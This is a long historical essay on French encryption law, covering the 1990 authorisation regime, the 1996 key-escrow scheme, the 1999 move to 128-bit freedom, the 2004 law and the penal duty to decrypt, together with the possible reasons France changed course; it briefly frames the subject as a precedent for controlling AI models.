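# France's Restrictions on Encryption, Their Relaxation in 1999, and What They Show About Controls on AI Models

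## How French law restricted encryption until 1996

Until 1999, France restricted its residents' use of strong encryption more tightly than almost any other democracy. Parliament partly relaxed a near-ban in 1996, and in January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people would be free to use encryption. People now cite cases of this kind in arguments about AI models, because a trained model, like an encryption program, is a file that anyone who has it can copy and send abroad.

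### Keys and key length

Encryption uses a secret key to transform data so that only holders of the right key can read it. In Julius Caesar's cipher, the writer moves every letter three places along the alphabet and the reader moves it back. Shifting the letters is the method, and the number three is the key. Anyone who knows the method can find the key by trying all 25 possible shifts. Modern ciphers use far more complicated methods, which their designers often publish, so secrecy depends on the key.

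A modern key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and the key length is the number of bits. A key of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try.

A machine from 1998 gives a sense of what this means in practice. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is an American digital-rights group, and with two partner firms it built the DES Cracker to attack DES, a 56-bit cipher that the US government and IBM had developed in the 1970s. The machine ran through candidate keys, decrypted a piece of the scrambled message with each, and set a key aside for closer checking only if the result looked like ordinary text. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, it held more than 1,800 purpose-built chips, cost under $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found the right key after 56 hours. In that time it had tried

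56 × 3,600 × 9 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys,

which is a quarter of the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ that 56 bits allow. (The builders had some luck, since a search of this kind covers half the keys on average.) The same speed gives these times for a complete search:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

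The DES Cracker came too late to affect the rules described below and is used here only for comparison. Both 40 bits and 128 bits became legal limits in France before the end of the 1990s. General Jean-Louis Desvignes, who ran the French government's information security service in the mid-1990s, recalled how a professor advising the government explained the difference, in a lecture published by the cipher specialists' association ARCSI (2010). The professor said that breaking 40 bits was like emptying a washbasin with a thimble, 56 bits a bathtub, and 128 bits the ocean. If anything, the comparison understates the gap between 40 and 56 bits, since a 56-bit search takes 65,536 times as long.

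The table covers only ciphers in which sender and receiver share one key. Public-key systems, in which each person has a public key and a private one, need much longer keys for the same strength. The table also assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. As Desvignes pointed out, a careless implementation can make a cipher insecure whatever its key length.

### War material, 1939 to 1990

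French law first treated encryption as a weapon. The decree-law of 18 April 1939 on war material, arms and ammunition covered cipher equipment. Castex (2021), in *Enjeux du chiffrement dans l'espace de régulation français et européen*, notes that a 1939 implementing decree put "cryptographic machines" in the first category of war material, along with military rifles and carbines. Barel (2007), in *Confidentialité et cryptographie en entreprise*, puts them in the second category, with jamming equipment and decoys. Barel relies on a 1973 decree, so the government had probably revised the list in between.

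The category made little difference to civilians, because professional or private use was unlawful unless the government exempted a particular commercial product from the list. For decades this troubled few people, since hardly anyone outside armies and embassies needed a cipher machine.

A decree of 18 February 1986 defined the controlled items as hardware or software designed to turn clear information into unintelligible information "by means of secret conventions", or to do the reverse, so the controls now covered programs as well as machines. It also somewhat widened the conditions under which commercial products could be exempted. Desvignes gives the smart card as the main example, because France was becoming the world leader in this product, which needs cryptography to work, and a strict arms regime would have stifled it. An order of July 1990 then set out the terms on which people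 could make, sell, own and use equipment for professional or private ends. These were all exceptions to a prohibition that stayed in place.

### Article 28 of the 1990 law

The next change came in Law 90-1170 of 29 December 1990, which reorganised the regulation of telecommunications. Article 28 gave encryption its own rules. In the unofficial English translation that Uszynski posted in *Laws Outside the U.S* (1994), the article covers the supply, export and use of encryption products and services, and classifies them by what they can do.

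A product that could have "no other use than authenticating a communication" or protecting the integrity of a message needed only a prior declaration. The supplier or user submitted a file to the state and did not have to wait for permission. Every other product needed prior authorisation from the Prime Minister.

The law distinguished between uses of cryptography by whether they obstructed wiretapping. Authentication proves who sent a message, and an integrity check proves that nobody altered it on the way. A bank needs both before it acts on a payment order, but an investigator who intercepts the order can still read it. Encryption for confidentiality hides the content, so the state kept the power to veto its use.

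Barel calls 1990 the turning point in French encryption law, with some reason. The 1990 law stopped classing encryption products as war material, except those specially designed for use with weapons. Civilians who wanted them no longer had to ask for an exception to the arms laws, and companies that only wanted to sign their messages could do so after filing papers. The law also allowed the government to create simplified procedures for particular products or groups of users.

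But encrypting a message to keep it private was still prohibited by default. Article 28 set no key length below which encryption was unrestricted, so a cipher for which the DES Cracker could have tried every key in 12 seconds needed the Prime Minister's authorisation, just as a 128-bit one did. The article applied to use as well as sale. The implementing decree of December 1992 listed products that protect stored data as well as those that protect communications, so the rules also covered a person encrypting files on a home computer. Tools that protect software against illegal copying were exempt, provided that they did not allow that software to be encrypted, directly or indirectly. Anyone unsure whether a product counted as encryption had to consult SCSSI, the security service that Desvignes later ran.

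Many encryption programs both sign and encrypt, including PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released as a free download in 1991. Because article 28 contained the words "no other use", its wording meant that someone who wanted PGP only for its signatures could not rely on a declaration, since the program could also encrypt text.

The bill that the National Assembly passed in October 1990, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la réglementation des télécommunications* (1990), contains the same division between declaration and authorisation but gives no reason for it. In the final law, Parliament justified the controls by the interests of national defence and of the state's internal and external security. Barel takes this as a sign that it was a security law, which seems right.

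Many states limited exports of encryption, but few also restricted its use at home, as France did. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey, found that most countries, rich and poor, had no controls on use. Barel lists only Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as other states with comparable rules. In a written reply to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government described its rules as very restrictive and accepted that Germany, Britain and the United States had no legal means of controlling use. It added that all three were debating some minimum control, which it thought inevitable.

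### Who obtained permission

Because this power was so broad, its effect depended largely on how officials used it. The *Service central de la sécurité des systèmes d'information* (SCSSI), which answered to the Prime Minister, handled both declarations and authorisations. According to Barel, its policy up to 1996 was to contain civilian and even commercial encryption while making electronic signatures easier to obtain.

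Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a computer network specialist, made the best-known public attack on that policy in the newspaper *Le Monde*. Bortzmeyer (1995), in *Pour la libéralisation du chiffrement en France*, reported that encryption was in practice reserved for soldiers, police officers and, to some extent, bankers, while private citizens, associations, universities and small firms went without. SCSSI kept its criteria secret and published no report on its activity, so applicants had to infer the policy from the results. Bortzmeyer inferred that an organisation first had to have needs that SCSSI thought worthy, and then had to prove its cipher weak enough for a well-equipped eavesdropper to break, which ruled out programs as strong as PGP.

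This was an outsider's guess, as Bortzmeyer acknowledged, but Desvignes's lecture supports much of it with an insider's account. According to Desvignes, the police and the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, both had a say on applications, and they cared about whether they could read the traffic. The police were less well equipped. In 1995 they could not break a 40-bit key, and until then they had relied on colleagues in defence to do it for them. They then decided that they no longer wanted to depend on anyone, demanded their own code-breaking equipment, and began to refuse every application they received. Some of the refusals went to bodies working for the Ministry of Defence, which Desvignes called a joke.

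Desvignes was defending his own record, since he later designed the 1996 reform, and he was speaking about fifteen years after the events. But his account reflects badly on his own side, which is a reason to believe it. It would also explain Bortzmeyer's observations. If the test in practice was whether the state could break the cipher, the limit on what French residents could use changed with the computing power of whichever agency held the veto. Once that agency was the police, the limit fell below 40 bits.

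Besides complaining about the procedure, Bortzmeyer's article disputed the official case for the controls, which was that wiretaps help to fight crime and that widespread encryption would make them useless. Bortzmeyer replied that this assumes only the lawful authorities listen in, and only to catch criminals. Readers in early 1995 had a recent counter-example, because in December 1994 several members of a unit at the Élysée, the President's office, had come under formal investigation for illegal telephone tapping. Bortzmeyer also argued that a ban on encryption helps criminals as well as hindering them, because an unprotected network is open to them too. Finally, the article pointed out that every advance in civil rights over two centuries could have helped some criminals, yet nobody had concluded that the advances should stop.

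These are decent arguments, and the point about who else is listening has held up best. Bortzmeyer also noted that Germany and Britain allowed domestic use of encryption and had no more crime than France, but this argument is weaker because crime rates depend on so many other things. The article also did not address the hardest case for its side, an investigation that fails because the police cannot read a message.

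### Penalties and enforcement

Under Article 28 of the statute, anyone who exported an encryption product or supplied an encryption service without authorisation faced a fine of 6,000 to 500,000 francs (roughly $1,200 to $100,000 at the time), one to three months in prison, or both. A court could also confiscate the equipment and bar the offender from applying for authorisation for up to two years, or five after a repeat offence. The Register's *France to end severe encryption restrictions* later described a broader offence and a harsher penalty, with anyone who encrypted a document without official approval before 1996 facing two to six months in prison.

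That list does not include use. In a parliamentary question of June 1996, the deputy Michel Terrot said that unauthorised supply or use was punished as a fifth-class *contravention*, the top grade of petty offence in French law (Terrot, in *Reseau Internet*). That fits article 28, which reserved prison for exporters and providers of services. A private person who encrypted a letter without authorisation was therefore committing an offence about as serious as a major traffic offence.

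The law's powers of investigation were more severe than its penalties. Besides police and customs officers, agents authorised by the Prime Minister could enter business premises and demand and copy documents, though they needed a judge's order to seize equipment. The Senate had voted against extending these powers beyond police and customs, but the National Assembly overrode it. Days later, the Constitutional Council struck down a nearly identical provision on telecommunications inspectors because it lacked safeguards. The encryption provision survived only because the deputies who brought the case had not challenged it, as Larcher (1991) explained in *Projet de loi modifiant le code des postes et des télécommunications*, a Senate committee report. The government then proposed limiting visits to business hours, barring the agents from premises that were also homes, and requiring them to inform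 the public prosecutor beforehand. Larcher's committee wanted to go further and require the prosecutor's permission and the presence of a police officer.

No prosecution for using encryption in these years has come to light. In a later note to the *Le Monde* article, Bortzmeyer wrote that people had ignored the rules for years, that government departments were themselves keen users of PGP, and that their correspondents did not go to prison. Courts may have heard cases that published accounts don't mention, but those accounts would surely mention a campaign against private users.

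The law was effective against institutions because they were easy to find and had something to lose. In December 1994 European network operators were discussing whether to let people use PGP to authenticate changes to a shared database. In a message preserved as RIPE's *Some more on PGP and such*, one operator saw no hope for the idea in France, because no organisation prosecutors could identify could recommend PGP and only individuals could do so without being punished. The newsletter Lambda printed an email from the engineering school at Compiègne, apparently sent soon after the 1996 reform, reporting a warning from SCSSI that staff risked arrest unless they took PGP off a public server at once. The school's networking director said that the original aim had been to offer authentication software.

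In June 1996, Terrot concluded that a drug trafficker or terrorist who used unbreakable encryption risked a trivial penalty, while honest French internet users could not lawfully publish a PGP key. The industry ministry replied on 29 July that uncontrolled encryption would endanger the state's legal right to intercept communications. It added that Parliament had just amended article 28, and that confidentiality would now be much easier to obtain for people who let an approved intermediary hold their keys.

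## Key escrow, the 1999 reversal and the controls that remained

The law of 26 July 1996 rewrote article 28 around key escrow, a system in which users deposit copies of their keys with a third party that must give them to the authorities on lawful demand. French residents could now use encryption of any strength, as long as a state-approved intermediary, the "trusted third party", held their keys.

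### Six regimes and a 40-bit line

Barel counts six regimes under the new law. Which one applied depended on what a product did, how long its keys were, and whether a person wanted to use it, sell it or bring it into the country. From lightest to heaviest, they were:

1. Freedom, for anyone using a product that only signed messages or checked their integrity.
2. Exemption from formalities, for listed equipment such as bank-card systems, television decoders, mobile phones and remote meter readers.
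3. Simplified declaration.
4. Ordinary declaration.
5. Declaration in place of authorisation, for categories that the government chose to move down by decree.
6. Authorisation, for products that kept messages confidential with keys longer than 40 bits.

The government set these categories by decree, so it could later change them without going back to Parliament, but suppliers at first had to guess what they would be. Mondaq's *Draft French Encryption Decrees*, a legal briefing written before the final texts, could only infer from past practice that 40-bit products would probably not need authorisation. The 1998 decrees did exempt them, letting anyone use keys of up to 40 bits without formalities but requiring the supplier to file a declaration.

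Above 40 bits, a user needed either an authorisation or a trusted third party to manage the keys. This escrow option covered only the use of encryption. The government's reply to de Chazeaux in *Question écrite n° 25102* said that use was free in every category if an approved body managed the keys, but it listed no such exception for supply or for imports from outside the European Community.

### From deposit to wiretap

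Suppose that in autumn 1998 an engineering firm in Lyon wants to encrypt the drawings it sends to its subcontractors with a 128-bit key, and chooses key escrow.

A third party, such as a bank or notary, can hold the key only with the Prime Minister's approval. It applies through SCSSI and is approved automatically if it receives no answer within four months. It must operate on French soil and employ some people with security clearance, as Andy Oram, an editor at the technical publisher O'Reilly, reported on Praxagora (1998). An order of 13 March 1998 set out how it should guard the keys. Staff work in a zone with controlled access and identify themselves with a physical token and a personal code. Ideally, the information needed to unlock the stored keys is split between two repositories under different operators, so that neither operator can read a key alone.

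The firm deposits only the keys that keep its messages confidential. It has no reason to hand over its signing keys, since a copy would let the holder forge its signature. If the firm loses a deposited key, it can ask for the copy.

Now an investigating judge suspects fraud and orders a wiretap. The intelligence services could also request one under the same law, that of 10 July 1991 on the secrecy of correspondence. The investigators record the encrypted traffic, obtain the key from the third party, which must hand it over, and decrypt the recordings. The firm plays no part in the decryption and need not know about it. This secrecy was the main attraction of escrow for the state.

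### Why the scheme stalled

The government meant to start early in 1997. Before it could, CLUSIF, an association of security managers from large French companies, wrote to Desvignes about the draft decree. *Leaked Letter Reveals French Key-Escrow Scheme* (Thorel, 1996) reports the letter's main complaint, that the draft described a purely "franco-français" project with no workable way for a French company to exchange encrypted messages with a partner abroad. CLUSIF also wanted the state to certify the encryption that third parties would offer, and to have rules for disputes between a user and a third party, for instance if the keys reached a competitor. CLUSIF's members included Bull and Thomson, the sort of customers the scheme needed. Bortzmeyer, speaking for French internet users, gave the smaller example of the international mailing lists on which security teams exchanged warnings. Members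 were urged to encrypt their messages, so French members would have to break the law or leave.

The decrees came in February and March 1998, some twenty months after the law. In an October 1997 opinion on the draft, which Barel quotes, the telecoms regulator (ART) noted that nobody had studied the economics of the third parties that would hold users' keys, or whether they could survive. It said that a trade that hardly existed elsewhere would need clearly defined responsibilities and a sound financial basis. Oram argued more bluntly that military-standard security would be expensive and that users who could store their own keys would see the third party as superfluous. This seems right, because a company may well pay for a backup of its keys but does not need one that the police can access. The only distinctive thing the third party had to sell was therefore permission to use strong encryption.

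The order of March 1998 also made little provision for clients whose third party went out of business. The third party had to tell them which others offered the same service. Valérie Sédallian, a French lawyer whom Oram cites, doubted that a court could ever establish that a third party had misused a key, because few experts could audit such a system and those few might need the secret services' approval.

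In July 1998 the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law and is the highest administrative court, published a report on the internet. According to Barincou (2022), in *Rapport de M. Barincou, conseiller*, a report by a judge of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, it found that escrow weighed heavily on companies and that no other country had set up such a system. It proposed a fallback in case France could not keep the scheme. Encryption products would have to let the sender or recipient recover the key, and that person would have to give it to the courts or the security services or face severe criminal penalties. (Barincou puts the 1996 threshold at 128 bits, but that figure dates from 1999.)

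It is uncertain how many escrow bodies SCSSI approved. An unsigned newsletter that jei (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, in *France tell NSA to shove it*, put the number at one. Its author did not know the rules well, however, and wrote in the same sentence that 40-bit keys went into escrow, when those keys were exempt. No official count is known. A very low number is still plausible, because nobody could apply under the new procedure before the decree of 24 February 1998, a decision could take four months, and the government had given up on the scheme by January 1999.

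One deputy also warned that a purely national escrow system would isolate France and burden its exporters. The government replied, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that the rules were a realistic and effective compromise. In November 1998 Martin-Lalande, in *Question écrite n° 21359*, reported that even the declaration for weak products was as burdensome in practice as the old authorisation. Many suppliers seemed to ignore the rules, and uncontrolled products, often of doubtful quality, were spreading among the general public. Martin-Lalande asked for free use and sale of encryption at the level common abroad, which the deputy took to be 56 bits. The government had already decided to free the use of 56-bit keys, according to another reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

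### The announcement of 19 January 1999

Jospin went much further. The Prime Minister announced the new policy after a meeting of the interministerial committee for the information society, as Blocman (1999), in *French Government Keen to Promote the Development of Internet in France*, recorded at the time. (Barel places the speech at Hourtin, a mistake that other accounts share.)

The text survives in French and in an English translation by Michelangeli (1999), in *Re*, a message to the same cryptography mailing list. Jospin said that the 1996 law strongly restricted the use of cryptography without enabling the authorities to fight criminals who used it. The government would therefore offer "a complete freedom of use of cryptography" and make escrow voluntary. In exchange, people would have to give the courts the decrypted text of encrypted documents on request or face criminal penalties.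 The state would also build up its own technical means. His proposal was close to the Conseil d'État's fallback, except that products would not need a key-recovery function.

These changes needed a new law, which Jospin expected to take months. In the meantime the government would raise the threshold for free use from 40 to 128 bits, since it could do that by decree.

In a later reply to Martin-Lalande, the government qualified the promise by saying it would keep export controls on keys longer than 56 bits. Although escrow would no longer be compulsory, the government would encourage people to use trusted third parties voluntarily and offer an official label to third parties that wanted one.

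### What "free up to 128 bits" meant

The government carried out the interim measure on 17 March 1999. Decree 99-200 listed the products and services that needed no formalities, and decree 99-199 listed those for which a declaration would replace an authorisation. Together they were less simple than the announcement. In its reply to de Chazeaux, in *Question écrite n° 25103*, the government set out the conditions:

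- Up to 40 bits, use was free.
- From 41 to 128 bits, use was free if the producer, a supplier or an importer had declared the product, or if a private individual used it solely for private purposes.
- If neither condition held, the user had to file a declaration.

A citizen could therefore encrypt letters at home with keys of up to 128 bits without worrying about the law. A company had to check that someone had declared its software, which was difficult because SCSSI did not have to publish its decisions and treated the whole procedure as a defence secret. De Chazeaux had asked in February 1999 how suppliers could prove to customers that they had complied. The government did not answer until May 2000, when it said that sellers had to state in writing which regime applied to a product and that buyers in doubt could ask SCSSI. It added that SCSSI proposed to list approved and declared products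 on its website if the suppliers agreed.

The declaration also became easier for suppliers. They had previously had to describe the cipher mathematically and simulate it in a language such as C or Pascal, unless they could refer to a file already lodged for the same method. According to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, they could now cite a recognised public standard instead. If SCSSI asked for nothing more within a month, the supplier could go ahead. Pornin (2000) wrote in *Re*, a message to the developers of the Linux operating system, that once someone had declared a system, anybody could redistribute it. This mattered for free software because many people distribute it and it often has no single supplier.

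According to Barel, a user of encryption above 128 bits still needed a product that the state had authorised for general use, an authorisation of their own, or a trusted third party to hold the keys. Escrow therefore remained in law, if not necessarily in practice, for more than five years after Jospin's announcement, because Parliament had not yet repealed it.

### The law of 2004

The government put its promises into a bill on the information society in June 2001, but Parliament never debated it and it lapsed. Law 2004-575 of 21 June 2004, on confidence in the digital economy, let everyone use encryption freely. It sets no limit on key length and does not require key escrow.

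Suppliers and importers of products that keep data confidential still had to file a declaration at least a month in advance. Barel, writing in 2007, considered this much more burdensome than the word "declaration" suggests. The technical file was the same as for an authorisation and could take a specialised engineer several weeks to prepare. In Barel's view, the main difference was that the security service (by then renamed DCSSI) had one month to respond to a declaration and four to respond to an authorisation request. The service could also ask for source code. The state had therefore stopped limiting what people used, but it still learned how the products worked, which is useful to anyone who may later have to break one.

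The table shows what a French firm had to do at each stage to use an encryption product for confidential messages. It covers only products bought from a supplier in France and leaves out the supplier's duties.

| Key length | 1995 | Mid-1998 | April 1999 | After the 2004 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Authorisation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 56 bits | Authorisation | Authorisation, or keys in escrow | Check that someone has declared the product; if not, declare its use | Nothing |
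| 128 bits | Authorisation | Authorisation, or keys in escrow | Check that someone has declared the product; if not, declare its use | Nothing |
| 256 bits | Authorisation | Authorisation, or keys in escrow | Authorisation, or keys in escrow | Nothing |

A firm that imported the product itself took on the importer's declaration as well, and still had to file one after 2004.

### The duty to decrypt

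The duty to decrypt that Jospin had announced, backed by criminal penalties, became law before the freedom to use encryption that it was meant to accompany. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government moved the offence from its stalled bill to one on everyday security, which Parliament passed on 15 November. The National Assembly's rapporteur cited early reports that the attackers had made some of their electronic messages unreadable. The measure was due to expire at the end of 2003, but Parliament made it permanent in March of that year.

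The offence, now article 434-15-2 of the penal code, applies to anyone who knows the key to an encryption product that someone may have used to prepare or commit a crime. If the judicial authorities demand it, that person must hand over the key or use it for them. Refusal carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000, or five years and €450,000 if compliance could have prevented a crime or limited its effects. The 2001 law also allowed magistrates to call on experts, and in some cases on the state's secret code-breaking resources. Separately, companies that provide encryption services must give intelligence agents the keys within 72 hours, unless they can show they are unable to.

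For years, prosecutors seem to have rarely used the offence. Barincou found that the Cour de cassation had considered no appeals about it before 2018. Most of the cases that followed involved suspected drug dealers who refused to give the police their phone passcodes.

Because suspects have a right to silence, the Cour de cassation first asked the Constitutional Council whether the offence could apply to them. The government's representative argued that only witnesses and other third parties could be forced to hand over a key. On 30 March 2018 the Council upheld the offence for suspects too, reasoning that the data already existed on the device regardless of the suspect's wishes and that giving up a key was not a confession. However, the investigation must already have identified encrypted data that may be linked to a crime, a judicial authority must make the demand, and there must be proof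 that the suspect knows the key.

The legal scholar M. Lacaze objected that European judges had so far applied the idea of evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will to things the body produces naturally. The objection has some force because a memorised passcode exists only in the suspect's head, even though the data may exist independently of the suspect's will. The Council did not address this difference.

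The courts then disagreed about whether a passcode was a decryption key. In May 2018 the police arrested a man with two iPhones in his car, and a court in Lille convicted him of drug offences but acquitted him of withholding the codes. The appeal court in Douai upheld the acquittal, reasoning that a passcode only unlocks the screen. The Cour de cassation overturned that judgment in October 2020, holding that a passcode counts as a key if it makes encrypted data readable, but the Douai court acquitted him again. On 7 November 2022 the Cour de cassation, sitting in its most senior formation, reaffirmed its 2020 ruling. Because modern smartphones encrypt their contents by default, the offence can apply to almost anyone who withholds the passcode to a phone that may have been used in a crime.

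### The dispute over messaging apps

This duty gives investigators less than escrow would have. Demanding a passcode alerts the person to the investigation, and that person may prefer the penalty for refusal to the penalty for the crime. The companies' duty doesn't make up for this, because apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. Only the users' devices hold the keys, so the provider can show that it has none to hand over.

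In 2025 the interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, backed a provision in a drug-trafficking bill that would have given investigators access to encrypted messages. Opponents call this kind of access a backdoor, a way into the data that bypasses the user's key. Deputies rejected the provision. Senators responded by adding Article 16 bis to a cybersecurity bill, against the government's wishes, and passed it that spring. *Loi Résilience* (Baba Aissa, 2026) explained that the article would have forbidden the state to impose backdoors on encrypted messaging services. A committee of deputies heard cryptographers on the article, including the founders of the French messaging company Olvid, in a session published by the Assemblée nationale. In the autumn the committee approved a broader version.

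The bill then stalled for about a year. In *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026), the parliamentary television channel LCP reported that several well-informed members of parliament blamed the intelligence services, above all the domestic service DGSI. The Prime Minister asked Florent Boudié, then a deputy, to study the question. Intelligence Online's *Messageries chiffrées* (2026) reported in July that the government had extended his mission after six months. In October, *WhatsApp, Telegram… un rapport remis au gouvernement défend la confidentialité des messages* (Paquette and Rees, 2026) revealed that Boudié's report favoured confidentiality.

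On 10 November 2026 deputies voted 69 to 37 to delete article 16 bis, in exchange for a government promise not to bring back any measure to weaken encrypted messaging before the end of the parliamentary session. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, told deputies that the article was too broad and would have ruled out intelligence techniques that the law already allowed. The deletion left the law unchanged and gave investigators no new power. The government is still looking for a "technical solution" that would give access without compromising encryption, according to Olcina (2026), in *WhatsApp, Signal, Messenger*.

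The bill was not yet law as of 12 November, according to MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026). The Assembly was due to vote on the whole text on 17 November, after which a joint committee of deputies and senators could still restore the article.

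## Why France changed course: Diffie and Landau's account and other explanations

The French state still wanted to read encrypted messages when it dropped its controls in 1999, and it has kept looking for ways to do so. Whitfield Diffie, who proposed public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1976, and Susan Landau, his colleague at Sun Microsystems, offer one explanation in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). The paper is a history of American export controls and mentions France's only in passing.

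Diffie and Landau write that Europe stopped cooperating with Washington on encryption after evidence emerged about Echelon, a network through which the United States, Britain and three other English-speaking countries intercepted communications. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was commercial spying. Countries with policies as different as Denmark, which had no controls on encryption, and France, which had strict domestic controls, then agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping, which encryption could provide.

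This explanation attributes the change to fear of espionage, not to diffusion (the spread of a technology beyond the reach of whoever wants to restrict it). Diffie and Landau argue that diffusion helped defeat the American export controls, but they do not say it forced France to change its law.

### What the French knew about Echelon

The two sources that Diffie and Landau cite for Echelon appeared after Jospin announced France's decision in January 1999, so they cannot have influenced it. Duncan Campbell wrote his report for the European Parliament in April 1999, and James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, published "Why We Spy on Our Allies" in March 2000.

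But the French government knew about Echelon before then. Leprevost notes in *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* that the European Parliament's technology assessment office had published a report on the network's role in surveillance in January 1998. In September 1998 the Parliament complained that Echelon mainly targeted governments, organisations and businesses, and recommended effective encryption as a defence. Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, expressed the government's concern in November. Just after Jospin's speech, Le Monde (1999) recalled both statements and called the new policy a concrete way of backing up Védrine's words.

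The text of Jospin's speech supports this reading. Young (1999) posted the French original the same day in *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto*. The speech's passage on encryption opens with the growth of electronic espionage, then turns to the faults of the 1996 law. The government later told a deputy, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that the change was one of several measures to protect companies and individuals from economic espionage.

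The newsletter that jei forwarded made the strongest version of the argument, that France had explicitly decided American eavesdropping did it more harm than terrorists who encrypted their messages. This claim is too strong, because Jospin named no country and discussed criminals a few lines later.

There is also evidence against the espionage explanation. After the decrees of March 1998, the government presented the escrow law itself as a first answer to users' need for confidentiality, in another reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Worry about spying was therefore compatible with keeping the controls, at least for a time. The interior ministry seems never to have been fully persuaded that encryption was the main answer to Echelon. When a deputy asked about Echelon in October 1999, the ministry replied, in a text published by the Assemblée nationale, that users' own caution and discretion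 were the only defence and that messages should never contain vital information. It mentioned freer encryption only after that.

### Online commerce and the 56-bit plan

Ministers talked about commerce at least as much as about spies. The day after the announcement, the finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, told deputies that France had to join the leading countries in email, online commerce and internet use (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 1058*). Shoppers needed a simple way to protect their card numbers, and companies wanted to keep documents such as contract bids from competitors. Le Monde added that French software firms were at a disadvantage because the law limited domestic demand for products with strong encryption, while their foreign competitors faced no such restriction.

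It is doubtful that the encryption law was what held France back. Only 8% of French adults used the web, against 10% of Germans and 15% of Britons. French users blamed the cost of connecting, which isn't a very good explanation either, since connections cost more in both Germany and Britain. Some observers told Le Monde that the law was a scapegoat. But the decision depended on what ministers believed, and Desvignes is sure that they believed the commercial case. Desvignes (2004) wrote in *Un aperçu de l’histoire de la Sécurité des systèmes d’information* that the government let itself be persuaded that any restriction would harm online commerce. In the 2010 lecture published by ARCSI, the winning argument was slightly different: that French encryption firms would sell more. Desvignes thought this stunningly naive, and said that American firms took the market instead.

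The lecture also describes the lobbying. A trade paper, *Le Monde Informatique*, demanded on its front page that the government free encryption, and a Paris lawyer who acted for Microsoft complained in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "cyber gulag". In the summer of 1997, after Jospin's election victory, the business daily *Les Échos* ran a serial story in which an adviser persuades Jospin to free the use of keys of up to 56 bits. Jospin then announced such a plan in a speech at Hourtin. Desvignes suspected that the serial was part of an influence campaign but offered no proof, and the newspaper may have guessed the plan.

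A government-appointed expert then estimated that, under the plan, the state would have to spend between a few tens of millions of francs and a billion (about €150 million) to keep reading intercepted messages encrypted with 56-bit keys, depending on how quickly it wanted the results. The expert still recommended 56 bits. According to ARCSI, American companies were asking for the same key length because that was what their own government let them export.

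The commercial explanation therefore accounts well for a move to 56 bits, but France went to 128 and promised to remove the limit. Le Monde reported at the time that the decision seemed to go far beyond what Microsoft, IBM and the rest of the industry lobby had asked for, and Desvignes himself admitted some surprise.

General Desvignes explained the change by saying that some of the people responsible did not understand exponents. This is a little self-serving, but there is evidence for it. Strauss-Kahn promised to give the security services the means to break any encryption the government deregulated. Desvignes recalled that a Professor Stern had already shown this was impossible.

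Fear of espionage explains the jump better. A 56-bit key is enough to stop a thief who wants card numbers, but not a foreign intelligence agency. The DES Cracker had made this public in July 1998, well after Jospin first promised 56 bits. *Busy days on the crypto front* (Bradner, 1999) reported that in January 1999 the same machine, working with 100,000 computers on the internet, broke another 56-bit key in less than 23 hours. A government worried about Echelon could no longer offer its companies 56 bits as protection. Jospin said he chose 128 bits because experts thought it would provide very high security for a long time. The opening of the speech and the size of the change suggest that he had foreign agencies in mind, though this is an inference.

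### European partners and the Wassenaar agreement

Other European governments had been pressing France to relax its rules. Andy Oram, writing on Praxagora (1999), asked two Americans with opposite loyalties about the reversal. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American interception agency, thought that corporate lobbying had more influence than civil-liberties groups, which were weak in France. He added that the European Union, Germany and the Nordic countries had "sniped at" French policy, and that France, which loves high technology, hated being called backward. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, agreed that European ministers had put great pressure on France.

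Some independent evidence supports this. In a 1997 policy paper, the European Commission was unenthusiastic about key escrow, observing that users could easily get round it and that it would work badly across borders. Jospin also said that the government had consulted its international partners. But these partners disagreed, and Britain and the German justice ministry still favoured controls.

Governments had not been steadily relaxing their controls on encryption, either. In December 1998, six weeks before Jospin's speech, France and 32 other countries revised the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger, although some of them had not restricted encryption exports before.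 Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the Clinton administration. According to ARCSI, the French delegation had defended its usual very strict position in the talks, and France's change of policy in January surprised nearly everyone.

Jospin had freed the domestic use of encryption, but France still controlled exports, which were what the Wassenaar agreement covered. Oram's conclusion on Praxagora that the encryption part of the agreement now appeared to be moot was therefore premature. European governments did not announce the end of encryption export controls among themselves and with close partners until June 2000.

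France's decision also put pressure on other countries. Baker pointed out that supporters of escrow could no longer tell manufacturers that only escrow products could be sold in France. ARCSI gives Desvignes's recollection of a meeting in Washington soon afterwards, where the head of the NSA asked what they should do now that France had given up. Nobody answered until Desvignes said that the other countries should have supported the French scheme instead of waiting to see how it went.

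### Software that anyone could download

Jospin mainly objected that the 1996 law burdened users without helping the police against criminals. Diffusion was part of the reason the law failed against criminals, who could get strong encryption without asking anyone for permission.

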